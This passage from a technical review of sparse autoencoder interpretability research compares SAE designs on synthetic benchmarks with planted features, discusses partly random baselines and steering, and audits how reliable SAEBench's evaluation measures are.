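Even a large dense part might not matter much for some purposes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) represented concepts as combinations of up to 16 directions, chosen for their influence on the model's later output. These combinations typically captured only 6 to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector. When the researchers swapped this part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. This suggests that a sparse linear description can capture much of what affects the output while missing most of the variance, but the result comes from one task on a company's own models, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

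The evidence supports linear features as a useful approximation for many concepts, but not as a complete account of activations. The one-direction assumption is weakest for concepts with a natural order or cycle, such as dates and temperatures. Whether the rest of an activation is sparse remains open.

### Simulators that break the assumptions

Bhalla and colleagues have built a simulator with curved features. It contains 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, placed at random in 128 dimensions. Each artificial activation is the sum of one point from each of a few shapes, plus noise. TopK SAEs with 512 latents represented the shapes most compactly when about four latents were active. With more active latents, the SAEs spread each shape over redundant latents, as the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B did. Bhalla and colleagues still assume that activations are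 sums of points from shapes, and they stress that they do not claim this is true of real networks.

Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on data with curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, from simple simulations to real activations. They report that SAE designs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. They also built a new SAE that allows for both properties, and it found concepts the others had missed. On synthetic data this is another matched test, so the experiments on real activations matter more to their case.

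An experimenter could violate the sparsity assumption by adding a dense random vector to every activation, with the same variances and correlations as the residuals of real SAEs. Scores on planted features would then show how much of this background an SAE can tolerate. The experimenter could also violate the assumption that feature directions are unrelated to correlations between features, by taking the directions from a trained toy model instead of drawing them at random.

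Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to SynthSAEBench, and a softer version of the rule that only one specific feature can be active at a time. They also suggest building simulators on rival hypotheses and checking which one makes SAEs behave most as they do on language models. A classifier like those Trost and colleagues trained on alignments would also be useful. Researchers could add the differences it relied on to the simulator one at a time and see which ones changed the ranking of SAE designs.

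## What tests on planted features have found

SAEs often reconstruct artificial activations well without finding the planted features. The designs that come closest to finding them vary between experiments, so the results are more useful for identifying failures than for choosing the best design.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues trained four SAE designs on their crowded simulator, in which an average of 20 features are active at a time. TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for every activation. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch, so some activations get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own.

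In one version of the data, every feature is active 0.625% of the time. In the other, the rates range from 6.3% down to about three in a million, to imitate the many rare latents that SAEs find in language models.

| Design | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

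With equal rates, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of BatchTopK's directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal rates, all four designs explained about 71%.

TopK's success is surprising because BatchTopK fits this simulator better in one respect. The number of active features varies, mostly between 11 and 29, and only BatchTopK can adjust to that. The result is an exception to Morrison's rule that the method closest to the simulator almost always does best. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training fewer alternative solutions to settle on.

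In the tests with unequal rates, the SAEs covered a larger share of feature occurrences than of features, because they found almost only the most common ones. In this simulator, the most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all occurrences, and the most common 7–9% account for 50–60%. TopK therefore missed mainly features that hardly ever appear, while the other designs missed a much larger share of occurrences. Rare features can still matter a great deal, for example to someone searching a language model for signs of deception.

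### Why wrong directions can reconstruct well

A large enough set of random directions can approximately reconstruct an activation. Suppose we have 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, all unrelated to the planted features. The closest one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given activation, so it accounts for 0.35², or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. If each later choice accounted for the same share of what remained, 20 choices would account for 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. Later choices do somewhat worse, and an SAE's encoder can't search this carefully, but the SAE can also adapt its directions to the data. An SAE can therefore explain 67% of the variance without any correct features.

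In data without noise, the correct features and strengths would explain 100%, so the 67% should raise suspicion by itself. The same figure might not raise suspicion on a language model, because nobody knows how much an ideal SAE would explain.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on planted features, some of which tended to occur together. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full set of features. The median cosine similarity between learned and planted directions was only 0.5 to 0.7, and the SAEs used about ten times as many latents as there were active features. A mathematical analysis of two features had suggested that the SAEs would merge features that occurred together, but none did. This suggests that training did not reach the best solutions for the sparse-coding objective, so a theory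 of the objective alone may not predict what a trained SAE learns.

### Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs on SynthSAEBench, with 15 to 45 active latents and five random seeds per setting. They scored the latents' directions by pairing each latent with a different planted feature and averaging the cosine similarities. They also scored each latent as a detector using F1, which combines *precision* (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with *recall* (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

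Matryoshka scored best on both measures, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but its reconstructions were poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstructions but poor feature scores. In Chanin's later set of 35 SAEs trained on the benchmark, the average cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79.

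Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the correct labels. The probes' average F1 was 0.974. A probe computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, as JumpReLU's encoder does for each latent. An encoder of this form could therefore have scored much higher than 0.88 with the right weights, but training without labels did not find them. Sidky and colleagues argued similarly when a classical method recovered the images that their network had missed.

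Matryoshka may have done well partly because the simulated data suited its design. It was designed for data with general and specific concepts. A small group of latents that must reconstruct everything alone has no room for separate dog and cat latents, so its animal latent has to respond to all animals. SynthSAEBench contains this kind of hierarchy. Matryoshka's first three nested groups also had 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, matching the numbers of features at the top three levels of the planted trees. These exact sizes can't be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka also led when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso switched to deeper trees with two branches per feature. But those data still had a hierarchy, and Matryoshka had no such advantage on the independent features used by Korznikov and colleagues.

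When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit reconstructed more of the variance while its feature scores fell. The other designs reconstructed less. The calculation with random directions suggests why Matching Pursuit differed. With 4,096 directions and 25 choices, a careful search could account for up to about 19% of an activation in 1,536 dimensions, 35% in 768 and 70% in 256, even if none of the directions were right. A more powerful encoder can use these accidental overlaps, so a better solver for the strengths does not necessarily lead to better features.

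Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and got a very different ranking. The feature score in the table is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match.

| Design | Variance explained, 20 latents active | Feature score | Variance explained, 100 latents active | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
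| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka now comes last, and the designs that reconstruct better also find better features, with one near-tie. Korznikov and colleagues say the results confirm their earlier findings, but the results also contradict the benchmark's main ranking. The two papers differ in how they score features and in how the designs were trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's settings to the synthetic data and gave Matryoshka an extra training term that revives inactive latents in each nested group. If such choices can move a design from first place to last on the same simulator, a ranking on that simulator is weak evidence of how the designs would rank on language models.

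### Do the results transfer to language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that they do, because five patterns from language models reappear on SynthSAEBench:

- Matryoshka scores well on feature quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but scores poorly on feature quality.
- SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes.
- Activating more latents raises recall and lowers precision.
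- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

Some of these patterns are more informative than others. More active latents would raise recall and lower precision in almost any data. Probes trained on correct labels should usually beat latents trained without them, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had already found that adding SAEs to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement on real activations. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally, but this is less impressive because JumpReLU was tuned.

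The patterns for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more specific, so they are better evidence. But the Matryoshka result did not hold up when Korznikov and colleagues trained it differently. A simulator with curved features might also reproduce all five patterns, and then the patterns would not be evidence for linear features over curved ones.

All five patterns were also known before the benchmark existed, so its designers could choose settings that reproduced them. A correct prediction about language models would be much more convincing. The benchmark suggests, for example, that Matching Pursuit's advantage in reconstruction should grow when a model has fewer dimensions for the same number of features. It also suggests that SAEs with a simple penalty on active latents should find better directions than other designs when features vary greatly in strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested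 neither prediction on a language model.

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's developers describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, partly by adapting a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010. If the same changes also improved SAEs on language models, that would have shown that the benchmark was useful. The developers had not yet checked this when the post appeared, and its author suspected that many of the gains came from over-optimising for one synthetic model.

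In the simulator of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered the planted features almost perfectly. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, however, versions of TopK with random components stayed competitive with the trained version, as they did for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success in the simulator was an artefact of the simple data. That is plausible but not certain, because the measures used on language models may be unable to detect better features.

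### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues tested those measures by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training, and a *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights, although its thresholds can change. In a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The idea came from an SAE whose explained variance reached 0.80 in the first 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions had hardly moved.

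The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average. Sparse probing measures how well the single most informative latent identifies a concept. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
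|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To measure interpretability, one language model described each latent from examples, and another predicted from the description when the latent would be active. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90.

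The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, which scored 0.69 against the trained SAE's 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against its 0.72 on editing. No single baseline matched the SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing. Across three layers in two language models, 41 of the 60 gaps in probing and editing were statistically significant. With only three runs per version, the other 19 do not show that the versions were equal.

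In two of the "frozen" baselines, the encoder still trains freely. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE in an audit of SAE measures, sparse probing barely changed (0.858 to 0.857) and interpretability stayed at 0.790, because these measures don't use the decoder. Freezing the decoder can therefore lower these scores only by changing what the encoder learns. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these measures, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

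The soft-frozen decoder is not really random either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, but a direction can still turn partway toward a feature. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, so a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even the strictest version they tried, with a limit of 0.95, allows a similarity of 0.31, and it scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the measures do not distinguish rough directions from accurate ones than that training is useless.

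Chanin's fully random SAE, which had the same average number of active latents as a trained one, supports this reading. It scored clearly lower than the trained SAE on all six measures in the audit, including interpretability (0.69 against 0.79) and causal editing (0.29 against 0.70). Its probing score of 0.74 was still high and could look respectable on its own, probably because some of its thousands of random latents happen to respond to a concept.

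Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the measures rather than a judgment of SAEs, and recommend testing every new design against all three baselines. Another check is to train the same SAE twice from different random starts. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between the two decoders is within 1.5% of the level for random decoders. Longer training made the decoders more similar, so some of these failures may come from stopping too early.

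### A defence based on steering

*AxBench* compared ways of *steering* a language model, that is, making it write about a chosen topic, and found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in the subtitle of *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They do not test frozen or random SAEs, so the paper does not address the earlier criticism, though its title seems to.

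They argue that *AxBench* used poorly chosen latents. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and looked for latents whose activity matched users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". They then fixed each chosen latent at a high value while Gemma-2-9B wrote its answers. On several forums, the scores came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model. When they used 100 random latents with their existing labels, the scores were about as poor as *AxBench* had reported, so the choice and labelling of latents matter.

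The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching latents and tuned the steering strength separately for each. The LoRA score came from the original *AxBench* topics, while the SAEs steered towards common tags that were probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the original topics, and it still beat the SAEs.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that some latents affect the output in the way their labels suggest. The method still worked without the filter that selected latents for their effect on the output, so the match with the tags was informative by itself. Applying the method to a soft-frozen SAE would show whether this kind of steering requires accurate directions.

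### Auditing the measures

Chanin's May 2026 audit checked six measures from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) in three ways. In the first two checks, which used real language models, Chanin repeated each measurement five times on the same SAE to see how much the score varied by chance, and tracked scores during training, on the assumption that a good measure's score should improve. The third check was the comparison with planted features on SynthSAEBench.

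Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) performed worst. SCR measures how much of a bias disappears when the tester switches off a few latents. It is adapted from Marks and colleagues' repair of a gender-biased profession classifier. TPP tests whether switching off latents can damage the classifier for one profession without damaging the others.

| Measure | Variation between repeats | During training | Rank correlation with planted directions |
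|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | Improves | +0.49 to +0.87 |
| Sparse probing on 113 data sets | 0.2% | Improves | Not tested |
| Interpretability | 0.5% | Improves | Not testable |
| Causal editing | 0.2% | Improves | Not testable |
| SCR | 3–7% | Often declines | −0.64 to +0.65 |
| TPP | 3–39% | Declines when many latents are switched off | −0.03 to +0.60 |

The ranges for SCR and TPP depend largely on how many latents the tester switches off. With 50 or more switched off, TPP declined during training for all four SAEs that Chanin tracked. With the usual ten, SCR declined for two of them. A researcher relying on these scores could conclude that training had made an SAE worse.

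At first, the results from planted features seem to count just as strongly against SCR. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the planted directions and strengths, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores.

But this check depends on the simulator's assumptions, and Chanin found that changing the simulator's settings could change the result. Among trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with planted truth was +0.90 with more variable feature strengths and −0.10 with more frequent features. Each of these figures comes from only five SAEs, so chance may explain much of the difference. When Chanin included the perfect and deliberately damaged SAEs, TPP's correlation was +0.18 on the standard simulator but between +0.65 and +0.77 on three variants. A tester who had started with one of those variants might have approved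 of TPP. The case against both measures is still convincing because it also rests on the noise and the declines during training, which do not depend on planted features.

Chanin considers the version of sparse probing with 113 data sets the most reliable of the six measures. But it did not detect the shuffled decoder, and neither did ordinary sparse probing or the interpretability score. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to steer a model, because steering depends on the decoder's directions. Causal editing was the only measure that detected the shuffling and also passed both checks on real models, but the soft-frozen decoder scored slightly higher on it than the fully trained SAE.
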